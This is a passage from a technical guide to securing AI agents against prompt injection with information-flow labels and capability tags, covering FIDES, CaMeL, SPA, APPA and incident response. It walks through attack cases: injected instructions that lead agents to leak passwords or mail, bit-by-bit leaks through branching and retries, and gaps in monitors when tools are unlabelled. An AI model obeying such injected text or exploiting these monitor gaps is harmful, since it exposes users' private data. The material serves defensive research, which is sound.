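After the 2025 attack, GitHub introduced optional labels that its Model Context Protocol (MCP) server attaches to the results it sends to agents. The documentation of the labelling code, pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), states that a separate service handles enforcement. The labels therefore don't protect an agent that ignores them.

Files from a public repository are labelled public and untrusted, because anyone can propose changes to them. Files from a private repository are labelled private and trusted, because only collaborators can add changes. This is a reasonable default, but a collaborator may copy in outside text that contains an injection, and the copy would be labelled trusted.

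Microsoft describes issues in private repositories as trusted, but version 1.0.5 of GitHub's code, published on 18 May 2026, labels all issues untrusted. GitHub has since released newer versions, so a builder should check which label the running server returns. "Untrusted" is the safer label if employees paste customers' messages into private issues.

All the results of a search across several repositories share one label. If any matching repository is private, the agent has to treat all the results as private, including those from public repositories. An empty result is labelled public because it contains no repository data, but it can still disclose something. For example, if an agent searches private repositories for the name of a possible takeover target and finds nothing, it can tell an outsider so without breaking the policy.

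### Enforcement in Copilot CLI and Agent Framework

Developers can turn on experimental enforcement of these labels in GitHub Copilot CLI with the `FIDES_IFC` setting. The agent then updates a context label after each tool result and prompts the user when a call fails the policy. When Microsoft described the feature, it covered selected tools from GitHub's MCP server and none from other MCP servers. If a developer also connects Copilot CLI to a mailbox, the labels may not cover the mail.

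Microsoft has also released a gateway that adds labels to servers that don't provide their own. For each tool, the developer has to describe the structure of its results, write a function that carries labels from inputs to outputs, and choose or write a policy. Existing tool descriptions can supply rougher labels. For example, the gateway could treat results from any tool that reaches the open internet as untrusted, and results from any tool that requires a login as private.

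Microsoft Agent Framework, a kit for building agents, has included FIDES since version 1.3.0. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the feature in May and calls it experimental. By default, the framework hides untrusted results in variables and has a quarantined model process them.

Microsoft demonstrates the checks with that hiding turned off. An agent reads a public bug report that contains an instruction to open a file of passwords and post its contents as a comment. The monitor allows the agent to open the file, which makes the context private, and then blocks the public comment. The passwords don't reach the attacker, but they still enter the context, so the builder needs narrow credentials to prevent the read.

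Microsoft lists several limitations. Once the context is untrusted, it stays that way for the rest of the run unless the developer explicitly removes the untrusted content. Approval prompts cover a single tool call and do not show the user the full set of labels behind the decision. The quarantined model can answer single questions but cannot hold a longer exchange.

The most serious gap is that the framework treats a tool's results as trusted and public if a developer forgets to label them. Suppose the builder of Alice's assistant labels the page fetcher but not the inbox. The attacker's message then enters the context as trusted text, and Alice's private mail enters as public data, so neither policy blocks a request to send that mail out. Microsoft is considering treating unlabelled results as untrusted instead.

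An assessor can test for this gap with harmless data. For each tool that reads data, the assessor has the agent read a test item and then try to send it to an outside address they control. If the call goes through without a prompt, either the label on the tool that read the item is missing or wrong, or the policy does not cover the tool that sent it.

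## Attaching permissions to each value: capability-based designs

A single label on the agent's context applies to everything the model has read. A finer design gives each value its own record of where it came from and who may receive it. Alice's assistant can then read a hostile email and still send a message that she dictated herself. In CaMeL, a leading design of this kind, these records are called capabilities, a term that also has an older meaning in computer security.

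### Two meanings of "capability"

Dennis and Van Horn introduced the term "capability" in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966). They used it to mean a pointer to an object, such as a region of memory, together with the operations its holder may perform on that object. The operating system keeps each program's capabilities in a list that the program cannot edit, so the program can't gain access by guessing a name or inventing a pointer.

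Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler that had permission to write files in a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. A user told it to save output under the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and couldn't have done so for the billing file because the user had no capability for it.

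A capability of this kind could let Alice's assistant reply to one particular message but not write to anyone else. It would not control what the reply contains, so an injection could still put her account number in it.

In CaMeL, a capability is a tag that follows a value and records the value's source and permitted readers. It restricts what a program may do with that value, whereas the older kind of capability gives its holder a right. Dongol uses the word in a third sense, for a tool that the agent currently holds and that a fence can withdraw.

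Some agent designs use the older meaning of "capability". *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes one called TACIT, in which the agent writes code in Scala. The compiler checks that the code cannot pass classified data to an operation it holds no capability for, such as sending data over the network. TACIT resisted all but one of 1,926 attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark.

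### How CaMeL checks a tool call

CaMeL builds on the division between a planner and a quarantined model. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, and Dongol describe a design that works like this:

1. The planner turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any untrusted text.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tags each value it reads.
3. When the program needs to make sense of untrusted text, the quarantined model answers a question about it. The interpreter derives the answer's tag from the tags of everything that model received.
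4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags on the arguments against a policy written for that tool.

The policy can set a different requirement for each argument. For example, Garby and colleagues built an agent that uses some of CaMeL's policies, and its rule for sending money requires that the recipient come from a trusted source and be allowed to read the amount, subject and date. An injection in a bill therefore can't supply the account to pay, and the payment's subject line can't reveal a secret to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

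### One private note, from read to refusal

Dongol modelled the tag check in a case called Tagged Dual LLM. It uses the same plan that leaked Alice's notes in the untagged version, but the interpreter now tags the notes as private and the email as public.

Suppose a note contains "Hospital on Thursday", and the email asks whether a parcel arrived and tells the model to quote the notes.

| Step | Value | Tag or decision |
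|---|---|---|
| Read Alice's notes | "Hospital on Thursday" | Private |
| Read the attacker's email | The question and the hidden instruction | Public |
| Write a reply from both | "It arrived. Hospital on Thursday." | Private, because the notes were an input |
| Send the reply to the attacker | The same text | Refused |

If the model ignores the hidden instruction and writes only "It arrived", the interpreter still tags the reply as private because the model received the notes. The monitor therefore blocks this reply too.

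The design is secure whatever the quarantined model does, because no reply reaches the attacker from either the real agent or Dongol's reference agent, so the attacker learns nothing about the notes. Dongol's verdict therefore doesn't show that tags can separate safe replies from unsafe ones.

If the question left out the notes, as suggested earlier, the reply would be marked public. Alice could approve the exact text of any reply that does need them.

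As with a fence, the refusal must not show the attacker the text the agent tried to send. Naming only the tool the monitor refused is harmless in this case.

### A leak that passes every tag check

In another of Dongol's cases, Tagged Branch, the plan uses the quarantined model's answer only to choose whether to send the attacker "1" or "0". The planner wrote both messages in advance, so both have a public tag and pass the check.

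The quarantined model's answer should depend only on the attacker's email, but an injection can make it depend on the notes. For example, the model might answer "1" exactly when a certain digit in the notes is odd. The attacker then learns one bit that the reference agent would never reveal. These bits accumulate over many emails, as they did with the choice of web address.

The tags in this case match CaMeL's normal mode, which tracks data but ignores the conditions that determine what the program does with it. CaMeL also has a strict mode that tags values with the conditions controlling them. In strict mode, the "1" and the "0" would both be private because the choice between them depends on a private answer, and the monitor would refuse both. Dongol does not prove that this mode closes the leak, leaving that to future work.

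Tracking decisions is harder than it looks. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter correctly blocks an email sent directly inside a branch that depends on a secret bank balance. But a program can get around this with two extra variables, in a trick that dates from the 1970s:

| Line of the program | Balance above the threshold | Balance at or below it |
|---|---|---|
| Set `tmp` and `rich` to true | Both public | Both public |
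| If the balance is above the threshold, set `tmp` to false | `tmp` becomes false and secret | Skipped |
| If `tmp` is true, set `rich` to false | Skipped, so `rich` stays true and public | `rich` becomes false and stays public |
| If `rich` is true, send an email | Sent | Not sent |

The email goes out only if the balance is high, yet `rich` is tagged public in both runs. The interpreter updates a tag only when a line runs, so it misses information revealed when a line is skipped.

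An attacker can't simply write this program into an email, because the planner never reads the email. The flaw still matters because a guarantee has to cover every program the planner might write.

Garby and colleagues also found a leak outside the interpreter. When a program fails, CaMeL tries again using an ordinary Python loop that it does not track. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so a series of attempts, each adapted to earlier results, could reveal the whole secret one bit at a time. CaMeL censors the error messages passed between attempts, but without a formal guarantee that this prevents the leak.

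### What the LLMbda calculus proves

Garby and colleagues propose the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. Its basic operations include sending a prompt, receiving the model's response, copying a conversation for a side task and clearing it. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation. Any code in the model's response runs under the conversation's label, so code the model writes after reading a stranger's email can produce only untrusted results.

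The language also guards against the trick with two variables. If a program tries to add a message to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret, the run stops. The stop may reveal one bit of the secret. In CaMeL, a loop outside the program could exploit such a leak repeatedly, but an LLMbda agent's retry loop is part of the program that the labels cover.

The main theorem is a version of noninterference for programs that may never finish and that call a model whose responses vary at random. Take two runs that differ only in data the observer may not see, such as Alice's account number. Let *μ*(*x*) and *ν*(*x*) be the probabilities that the first and second run finish with the observable result *x*. The theorem states that some *ω* satisfies:

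*μ*(*x*) ≤ *ω*(*x*) and *ν*(*x*) ≤ *ω*(*x*) for every *x*, with ∑<sub>*x*</sub> *ω*(*x*) ≤ 1

If both runs always finish, *μ* and *ν* each add up to 1, so both must equal *ω*. The observer then gets each result with the same probability whatever the secret is. If the runs fail to finish with probabilities *p* and *q*, the statistical distance between *μ* and *ν* is at most (*p* + *q*)/2. For example, if each run fails to finish 2% of the time, the secret can change the probability of any observable outcome by at most two percentage points. A run counts as unfinished if a policy check stops it, so the bound is weaker for an agent that its checks often block.

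The proof finds *ω* using a modified interpreter that skips any computation as soon as its label rises above the observer's level. This interpreter's result cannot depend on the secret, and it finishes at least as often as the original. The theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. The proof checker Lean verified the theorem, and the interpreter in the proofs is the same program that calls the model.

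Agents sometimes have to act on untrusted data, so the language has an operation called `endorse` that relabels data as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsing data cannot release a secret, whatever inputs the attacker chooses. But if a program endorses an attacker's payment details, the theorem doesn't rule out the payment.

The guarantees also depend on the developer labeling sources correctly and putting checks on the tools that matter. The calculus treats all data sources as part of the program, and Garby and colleagues list live interaction with outside tools as a limitation.

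### Randori and the CaMeL reruns

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in the language. It first practises on made-up data with tools that have no real effect, so that it doesn't learn from failures that depend on secrets. It can rewrite its program as often as it needs to during practice, and then it writes a final version for the real account.

They tested Randori on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each task three times, and reran CaMeL for comparison. The table shows the share of tasks completed when no attack was present.

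| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Randori without endorsement | Not tested | 54.2% |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Turning on CaMeL's checks cut its completion rate almost in half. Randori's checks were always on, but the comparison favours it because its policies are looser than CaMeL's and its planner may endorse data. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more. The results suggest that an agent can enforce labels without halving its completion rate, but they don't show that the new language caused the difference.

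Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs across three models. In both, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Randori blocked this attack when it could not endorse data, but then it also couldn't pay a genuine bill from a file.

Much of the protection came from fixing the plan in advance. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call or file read that the program for the user's task would never contain.

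Fixing the plan in advance does not always stop an attack. In one task, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner wrote a program with a separate call for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose which tools ran. Attackers succeeded this way twice when the policy checks were off, but no attack succeeded in any run that finished with the checks on.

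### Keeping labels across requests in SPA

Labels also have to persist from one request to the next. Girrens and Wang consider an agent that retrieves and stores an invoice containing an attacker's account number on Monday. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the planner reads the stored invoice, an instruction in it can change Tuesday's plan. Even if the planner never reads it, the agent may pay the wrong account.

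Their system, SPA, splits every stored result into three parts:

- The value, such as the invoice's contents, which the planner never receives.
- The value's label.
- A description of what the value is and why the agent obtained it, which the planner wrote itself.

On Tuesday, the planner uses the descriptions to find the invoice and adds a step that retrieves it and restores Monday's label. If the payment tool requires trusted input, SPA rejects the plan before any tool runs.

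SPA can check a plan in advance because the planning language is simple. A plan can only retrieve stored data, call a tool, query the quarantined model, display something, branch or loop. SPA checks both sides of every branch as if each step inside had also read the condition. Variables set inside a branch disappear when the branch ends, so a plan cannot contain the two-variable trick. The planner also gets only one attempt per request, which rules out retry loops that leak data.

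To test reuse, Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests. They used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano. In the original single-request version, they ran 949 attacks per setting. The attacker knew the correct sequence of tools.

| Setting | Tasks completed, single request | Successful attacks, single request | Tasks completed, several requests | Successful attacks, several requests |
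|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner receives stored values; flow checks off | Not tested | Not tested | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Planner receives descriptions only; flow checks off | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Planner receives descriptions only; flow checks on | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Hiding the stored values did little harm to performance. With the flow checks off, the planner retrieved the right earlier result in 95.4% of the cases where the agent had stored one. The rate was 80.1% when cases where the agent had failed to store one were included.

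The flow checks rejected many more runs, about 53% in the single-request test, mostly because a plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input. SPA has no way to mark untrusted data as trusted, so it would also block payment of a genuine invoice labeled untrusted.

The security results are weaker evidence than the low attack success rates suggest. In the single-request test, only four attacks succeeded with the flow checks off, so the checks had little to stop. In the multi-request test, two successes recorded with the checks on came from travel tasks in which SPA had already rejected the plan. The attacks also weren't designed to be stored and take effect later. Even when the planner received the stored values, only 0.6% succeeded, so the test provides little evidence of how SPA would perform against an attacker who targets its memory.

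An optional mode hides the installed tools' names and descriptions from the planner, because a malicious tool could put instructions in them. The planner invents the tools it needs, and SPA then looks for real ones that match. This failed in about three-quarters of runs, and the agent completed at most 14.1% of tasks.

### Value tags compared with one context label

Tags on values are more precise as long as the values stay separate. This advantage disappears when one model reads several values together, as the refused honest reply shows. FIDES, which labels both the planner's context and each hidden variable, falls between the two approaches.

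Precision also depends on the policy. SPA labels each value but applies one requirement to all of a tool's arguments. If its mail tool requires trusted input, the assistant can't forward a stranger's email to Alice's colleague, but if the tool accepts untrusted input, a stranger's text can also supply the recipient. A policy that covers each argument separately, as in CaMeL and FIDES, can require a trusted recipient and still allow untrusted text in the body.

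Such policies take more work to write and are easier to get wrong. Girrens and Wang warn that CaMeL's guarantees depend on every tool's policy being correct and complete. For example, Randori's published rule for sending money requires a trusted recipient, but its rule for scheduling a payment checks only the amount, so a stranger's text could supply the recipient of a scheduled payment. SPA needs less policy code, but someone still has to choose the input and output labels for each tool.

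The checks' effect on task completion follows no simple pattern. The table compares how far completion of AgentDojo's banking tasks fell when researchers turned the checks on. The first two rows come from the FIDES experiment described earlier.

| Agent and model | What has a label | Fall in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, GPT-4o | The whole context | 61.3 points |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | The planner's context and each hidden variable | 12.5 points |
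| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | Each value | 29.2 points |
| SPA, GPT-5.4-nano | Each value | 6.3 points |

The table doesn't support a ranking of the designs because the models and policies differ. SPA lost 6.3 points in banking but 35 in travel, where the basic planner with a context label lost none. The size of the loss probably depends at least as much on what a policy forbids, and how often the user's tasks require it, as on whether the labels cover single values or the whole context.

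## What can still be done after a sensitive read

A policy check can block an email that contains Alice's account number, but the number stays in the assistant's context, and the application may have copied it into a log or a saved note. How much the builder can undo depends on where the number has been copied or sent.

### What is reversible and what is permanent

| Where the data is | What the builder can reverse | What the builder can only contain | What is permanent |
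|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the context | The agent's access, by discarding the context | Use of the data while the session continues | Nothing |
| Also in memory, summaries or logs | Copies that the builder can find and delete | Backups, evidence and the model provider's copies | Possibly copies already used in training |
| With an outsider | The value of a stolen password or token, by replacing it | Further leaks | The outsider's knowledge of anything irreplaceable |

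The first row strictly applies only to a model that runs locally, because a hosted model's provider has also received the context. Training on user inputs is easy to overlook. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, notes that user inputs may end up in future training data and recommends tracking which ones do.

Once an outsider has read sensitive data, the builder can only make the data useless, which requires that someone can replace it. Changing a stolen password stops it from working, although it doesn't undo what the thief has already done with it. A bank can give Alice a new account number, but that takes more trouble. Nobody can replace a diagnosis, so its disclosure is permanent.

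### The order of the response

Most official guidance on security incidents predates agents. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, covers containment and recovery for computer systems in general. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from the Australian agency ASD's ACSC, deals with agents directly. ASD's ACSC released it jointly with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, according to the US cyber security agency CISA (2026). The guidance recommends that organisations develop and test procedures for recovering from a compromised agent, but does not set out the steps.

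The following order for Alice's assistant combines this guidance with more specific advice from industry and researchers:

1. Deny every tool and display that can send data out, including queued messages.
2. Copy the context, the tool-call log and the agent's memory to a place the agent cannot change.
3. Revoke every credential that the agent held or read, and give the replacements only to a clean session.
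4. End the session and discard its context.
5. Search for copies in summaries, memory, search indexes and other agents.
6. Work out what the agent sent and to whom, and notify the people affected.

The sources disagree about which step comes first. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment, while *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, begins by revoking credentials and blocking outgoing traffic. Responders can achieve both aims by starting with containment steps that destroy no evidence, such as withdrawing the mail tool, which leaves the context intact. The coalition's containment measures also include purging the conversation history and resetting memory, which would erase the record of what the agent read, so these have to wait until the copies are made.

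Data can also keep leaving after the agent stops. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore lists automatic forwarding and synchronisation among the first things to turn off. For example, if Alice's assistant could create mail rules, an injection could make it add one that forwards her new mail to the attacker, and the rule would keep working after the session ended.

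The preserved evidence is another copy of the secret. NIST recommends that only authorised staff have access to incident records. ASD's ACSC recommends that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete them. Otherwise, a hijacked agent instructed to clean up could delete the evidence of the theft. Rerunning the agent can't replace the original record, because a model may respond differently to the same input.

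The third step separates revoking a credential from replacing it because a proxy may pass the new token to the session still running. Alice should also consider anything the assistant read that gives access to something else. If it opened a recent password-reset notice, the attacker may have used its link before she revoked the mail token.

Ending the session means losing unfinished work. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that accepts this loss. After each step, the system checks whether the agent's action caused an incident. If it did, the agent carries out a prepared response and then abandons the original task, and the system derives a rule to catch similar plans later. But an agent that is following an attacker's instructions may not carry out the response properly, so software outside the model should cut off the tools and end the session.

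The final review should extend beyond the session that raised the alarm. NIST warns that a superficial search can leave an incident continuing elsewhere. If the attacker's message went to several of Alice's colleagues, their assistants may have read it too. Good records also limit the disruption by showing how far the incident has spread. The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, warns that organisations that cannot determine this may suspend the whole system.

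Restoring the assistant's memory from a backup made after the attacker's message arrived may bring back the injected instruction, so the builder should check the backup first, as NIST advises for backups generally. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends restoring network and messaging rights gradually, after replacing the credentials and testing the system. The builder should restore the tools only in a fresh session, for the reasons given earlier.

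### Finding copies that outlast the session

A search for Alice's 16-digit number will find exact copies but miss a summary that mentions "the account ending in 4417" or a paraphrase of her bank statement in a task handed to another agent. It is safer to search by origin, treating everything the agent wrote after the lookup as a possible copy. The builder can do this only if the log records when the agent wrote each item and what was in its context at the time.

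*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes between blocking a harmful event, repairing the item that caused it, and repairing everything derived from that item. If the builder deletes a poisoned note but leaves a summary based on it, only the original item has been repaired. According to the survey, anyone who claims a full recovery should identify the derived copies, test whether they still have any influence, and disclose which ones cannot be reached.

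The search for saved secrets should also cover saved instructions. *AgentCanary* (2026) found that most of the models it tested examined retrieved memories less carefully than new outside text, so a poisoned note could affect later, unrelated requests. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted much better than the others, and newer models may too. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends deleting or relabelling suspicious memories, and resetting the agent if they have affected its planning.

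There is little evidence about how well any of this works. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) counted 452 safeguards in the research literature on attacks against agents. Only 14 were for correcting compromised state, and two were for recovery.

### Why telling the model to forget does not work

If Alice types "forget my account number", the application adds her message to the end of the context and sends the whole context, including the number, to the model again. The model may stop mentioning the number, but a later prompt injection can still get the model to reveal it.

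The application can remove the number from the context, because it assembles the context for each request. It has to discard the lookup and everything after it, since the model may have repeated part of the number in later messages.

Labels lead to the same conclusion, because further reading can only add restrictions. If the monitor has blocked an email because its recipient may not read the context, nothing the agent reads afterwards can unblock it. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves this, and proves the same for a call blocked because the context is not trusted enough.

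### Two checks around each tool call

APPA (Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra) is a runtime monitor that enforces labels and offers the agent approved ways to continue after a refusal. Before each tool call, it works out which label the context would have if the result matched the tool's description, and applies the policy to that label. After the call, it checks the actual result before letting it into the context.

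The first check matters for tools that read and send data in one step. In one of the researchers' test tasks, a tool reads a confidential finance ledger and emails it to an outside lawyer. Before the call, the context contains nothing confidential, so its permitted readers are {internal, external}, while the ledger's permitted readers are {internal}.

| Label the monitor checks | Permitted readers | May the outside lawyer receive the email? |
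|---|---|---|
| The context before the call | {internal, external} | Yes, so the ledger leaks |
| The context combined with the ledger | {internal, external} ∩ {internal} = {internal} | No, so the tool never runs |

A monitor that checks only the current context would not detect that the ledger was confidential until the email had gone out. This can happen even if the model never receives the ledger, because the tool moves the data itself.

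The first check depends on an accurate description of the tool. If the description omits the ledger, the monitor allows the email. The second check can then keep the result out of the context, but it can't recall the email.

Some tools have no description of this kind. Microsoft's framework treats their results as trusted and public by default, whereas APPA marks them "unknown". The agent can work with unknown data until a check needs the label. A program that the builder registered in advance must then supply a label no more permissive than a fixed limit. If no such program exists, the check fails.

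### Disposable child contexts

When a read would make the context's label more restrictive, the agent can either accept the restriction or read the data in a child context. The child starts with a copy of the parent's conversation and label. When it reads the sensitive or untrusted data, only its own label changes.

Suppose a support agent has to read a customer's ticket from an internal database and then post a public bug report. If it reads the ticket in its main context, it can no longer post publicly without special approval. If a child agent reads the ticket and returns only the information needed for the report, the parent agent can still post.

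A child agent has to inherit its parent's label, or the parent could remove the restrictions on a secret by passing it to the child. Creating a child therefore can't undo an earlier read. Once Alice's account number is in the parent's context, every new child starts with the number and its restrictions.

A child context can end in three ways:

- The agent discards it, which leaves the parent's context and label exactly as they were.
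- It returns a value with the value's ordinary label. If the parent accepts the value, the parent takes on any new restrictions.
- It returns a value that has passed through a registered sanitiser or a check on its form, and the builder's policy determines the label.

Discarding a child is the closest an agent comes to undoing a read, but it doesn't undo actions outside the conversation, such as sending an email. APPA records these actions in a log shared by parent and child, so an agent can't use a new child to repeat an action that the policy allows only once.

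### Restricted return values

APPA's check on form works much like the restricted return types described earlier. Before the child reads anything, the parent specifies what the child may return, which cannot include free text. In the researchers' example, a child reads a public web page about a software fault and returns a ticket number, a severity and the name of a component.

As with those types, a permitted answer can still be false or contain a secret. For example, an injection in the page can make the child return "low" for a critical fault. The builder therefore has to decide in the policy whether an answer that passes the check is trusted or public. Marking the severity as trusted means accepting any permitted value that a hostile child might return.

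### Sanitisers and approval for one exact call

Releasing private data deliberately, or declassifying it, requires either changing the data or approving the release. APPA keeps the two separate.

A sanitiser is ordinary software that the builder has registered to turn restricted data into a cleaner version with a specified label. In one test task, the agent has to email the name of a new employee's "onboarding buddy", which is in a confidential personnel file. A sanitiser removes the other personal details so that the name can be sent. It works on a known kind of record before the main context receives it, whereas an output filter has to recognise secrets in whatever the model later writes. If the sanitiser misses a detail, the monitor will treat that detail as safe to release.

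An approval lets one exact call run even though it fails the policy. If Alice approves an email that sends her account number to her accountant, the approval covers only that recipient and text. It doesn't change the label, so another email to the accountant needs a new approval.

The approver can be a person, a fixed rule or another model. The builder sets a mandate in advance that limits which recipients and kinds of exception the approver may allow. The agent's model can't forge an approval or widen the mandate, even if an attacker controls everything the model reads. The model can still request an approval within the mandate, and a careless approver may grant it.

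Some blocks need neither remedy. For example, a policy may require the agent to record a legal clearance before it sends contract terms to a client. If that step is missing, the monitor reports it, and the agent can complete it and try again. APPA looks for such routes by searching the finite set of moves the builder has registered. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that the search finds a route whenever one exists among those moves.

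### The 6,600 test episodes

The researchers tested APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They ran 3,600 episodes on AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks involving poisoned memory, hijacked agents and data theft. They ran another 3,000 on Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 office tasks, many of which require the agent to do further work after reading private or untrusted data. Half of all episodes used a prompt that encouraged the agent to follow instructions embedded in data.

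No attack succeeded in the 1,320 episodes, out of 6,600, that had APPA's protections on. The agents completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, model and prompt. The other episodes tested unprotected agents and two configurations of FIDES in Microsoft's framework. The table combines the results for all three models and both prompts.

| Agent | AgentThreatBench tasks completed | AgentThreatBench attacks succeeded | Bench-Corp tasks completed | Bench-Corp attacks succeeded |
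|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive policy | 89.7% | 36.7% | 91.0% | 32.8% |
| APPA | 70.8% | 0% | 89.2% | 0% |
| FIDES, labels and checks only | 66.4% | 14.4% | 40.5% | 31.7% |
| FIDES with hidden variables and a quarantined model | 47.4% | 8.6% | 41.0% | 31.2% |

On Bench-Corp, APPA barely reduced the number of completed tasks. The comparison with FIDES is much less informative, because the researchers wrote FIDES policies that left out several rules Bench-Corp tests, such as exact recipients and sending something only once, so FIDES couldn't enforce them.

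A further test with GPT-5.6 Luna measured how much the recovery routes contributed on Bench-Corp:

| Version of APPA | Tasks completed | Attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.0% | 0% |
| Without child contexts | 56.5% | 0% |
| Without the remedies offered after a refusal | 35.0% | 0% |

The monitor stopped every attack in all three versions, so the recovery routes made no measured difference to security, but they did determine whether the agent could finish its work.

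APPA did worst on AgentThreatBench's memory tasks, completing just under half of them. Part of the loss came from the scoring, because three of the ten tasks required an exact phrase that a correct answer in a restricted form often lacked. But users often want an answer in sentences, so part of the loss is a real drawback of restricting what a child can return.

In a separate test of approvals, APPA withheld all 30 messages to unauthorised recipients and delivered 24 of 30 authorised ones. In the other six cases, the task was not completed, but nothing leaked.

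No attack succeeded, which is encouraging but does not show that the success rate is very low. The 1,320 episodes repeat only 44 tasks, and 44 independent trials could not rule out a success rate of about 7%. The researchers also knew the tasks when they wrote the policies, and the attacks did not adapt to APPA.

The evaluation leaves out AgentDojo, the benchmark behind many of the results described earlier, because its attacks don't work on newer models. GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of the injections in 160 unprotected workspace episodes, compared with 31% for GPT-4o. AgentDojo's tasks also usually end after one main action, so they can't show whether an agent can still work after a sensitive read.

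### What APPA takes on trust

APPA enforces its rules without relying on the model to follow them, but it depends on the monitor's own code, the tool descriptions, the sanitisers, the programs that assign missing labels, and the code that checks return values. An error in any of these can release data while every check appears to pass. The design also does not cover leaks through timing.

A builder can put APPA's two checks in a gateway between the agent and its tools. But child contexts require control over what the model receives, which a builder using someone else's finished agent may not have.

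The shared log is accurate only if the tools report to it correctly. If the mail service sends Alice's message but the connection fails before it confirms, APPA doesn't count the message as sent. A rule that allows the email only once would then let the assistant send it again. To prevent this, the builder has to check with the mail service before retrying, or give each message an identifier that lets the service reject duplicates.

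## Choosing a design and testing it

A builder can do little about data that has already reached an outsider, so the main decisions come before the run and depend on the task. The tables below apply five designs to three jobs for Alice's assistant: summarising her inbox, replying to a stranger with her free times, and following the instructions in an emailed invoice. The designs are narrow credentials, a fence, a dual-LLM planner that never reads the mail, information-flow labels on the context, and tags on each value.

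### Summarising the inbox

The assistant has to read mail and show Alice a summary. It doesn't have to send anything, so all five designs can protect this job with almost no downside.

| Design | What it protects | Steps that fail | What the builder must trust | What can still leak or go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials: read-only mail, no other tools | The account number; the mailbox, against sending and deletion | None | The mail service's access checks | An image in the summary carries mail out |
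| Fence at the first email | All data, against outgoing calls | Opening a link in a message | The monitor and its list of withdrawn tools | The same image leak |
| Dual LLM | The choice of tool calls | Choosing a next step from an email's content | The software that keeps mail from the planner | The same image leak |
| Context labels | Mail, against anyone who may not read it | None | The label on every tool that reads data | The same image leak, unless a policy covers the display |
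| Value tags | Each private value, against anyone who may not read it | None | The interpreter and each tool's policy | The same image leak, unless a policy covers the display |

The display should therefore show plain text and load nothing. If it does, a read-only credential and a fence are enough for this job and much easier to build than a dual-LLM system. None of the five designs stops a hostile email from making the summary false.

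### Replying with free times

This job requires the assistant to disclose something private. The stranger should learn when Alice is free, but nothing about her appointments or her other mail.

| Design | What it protects | Steps that fail | What the builder must trust | What can still leak or go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials: "free" or "busy" only; one message and a reply to its sender | Appointment details, the account number and other mail | None | The calendar and mail services | More free times than the stranger needed |
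| Fence | Everything, because no message leaves | Sending the reply | The monitor | Nothing through the withdrawn tools |
| Dual LLM, with the requested time from a fixed list | The recipient and appointment details | Requests that don't fit the list | The controller and the prepared reply | Whether Alice is free at any time the attacker asks about |
| Context labels | Everything that only Alice may read | Replying without Alice's approval | The labels and Alice's review | Anything she approves by mistake |
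| Value tags, with a rule that releases free times | Every private value except free times | Replies that a model writes from private and untrusted text together | The release rule and the interpreter | Information in the choice between permitted replies |

An attacker can also ask repeatedly. If Alice works 20 days a month, with eight one-hour slots a day, and every reply covers three slots, 54 requests reveal her availability for the whole month. A builder who lets the assistant reply automatically should limit how many replies it sends per day.

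### Following an emailed invoice

Suppose Alice asks the assistant to do whatever an invoice requires, and the invoice contains a payee, an amount and a request to email a confirmation. Text written by a stranger now determines which steps the assistant takes, as well as the values it uses. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* notes that this rules out an ordinary dual-LLM design.

| Design | What it protects | Steps that fail | What the builder must trust | What can still leak or go wrong |
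|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials: existing payees only, up to a limit | Alice's money, against new payees and large sums | Paying a new supplier | The bank's payee list and limit | A false amount or a second payment |
| Fence | Money and data | Paying and confirming | The monitor | Nothing through the withdrawn tools |
| Dual LLM, with a payment procedure written in advance | The choice of steps | Any step that only the invoice specifies | The procedure | A false amount |
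| Context labels | Money and data, until Alice endorses the invoice | Paying without her endorsement | Alice's judgement of the invoice | Anything in a fraudulent invoice that she endorses |
| Value tags, with the payee from Alice's records | The payee | Paying a new account; extra steps in the invoice | The policy for each argument | A false amount; private data in the payment reference, if no rule covers it |

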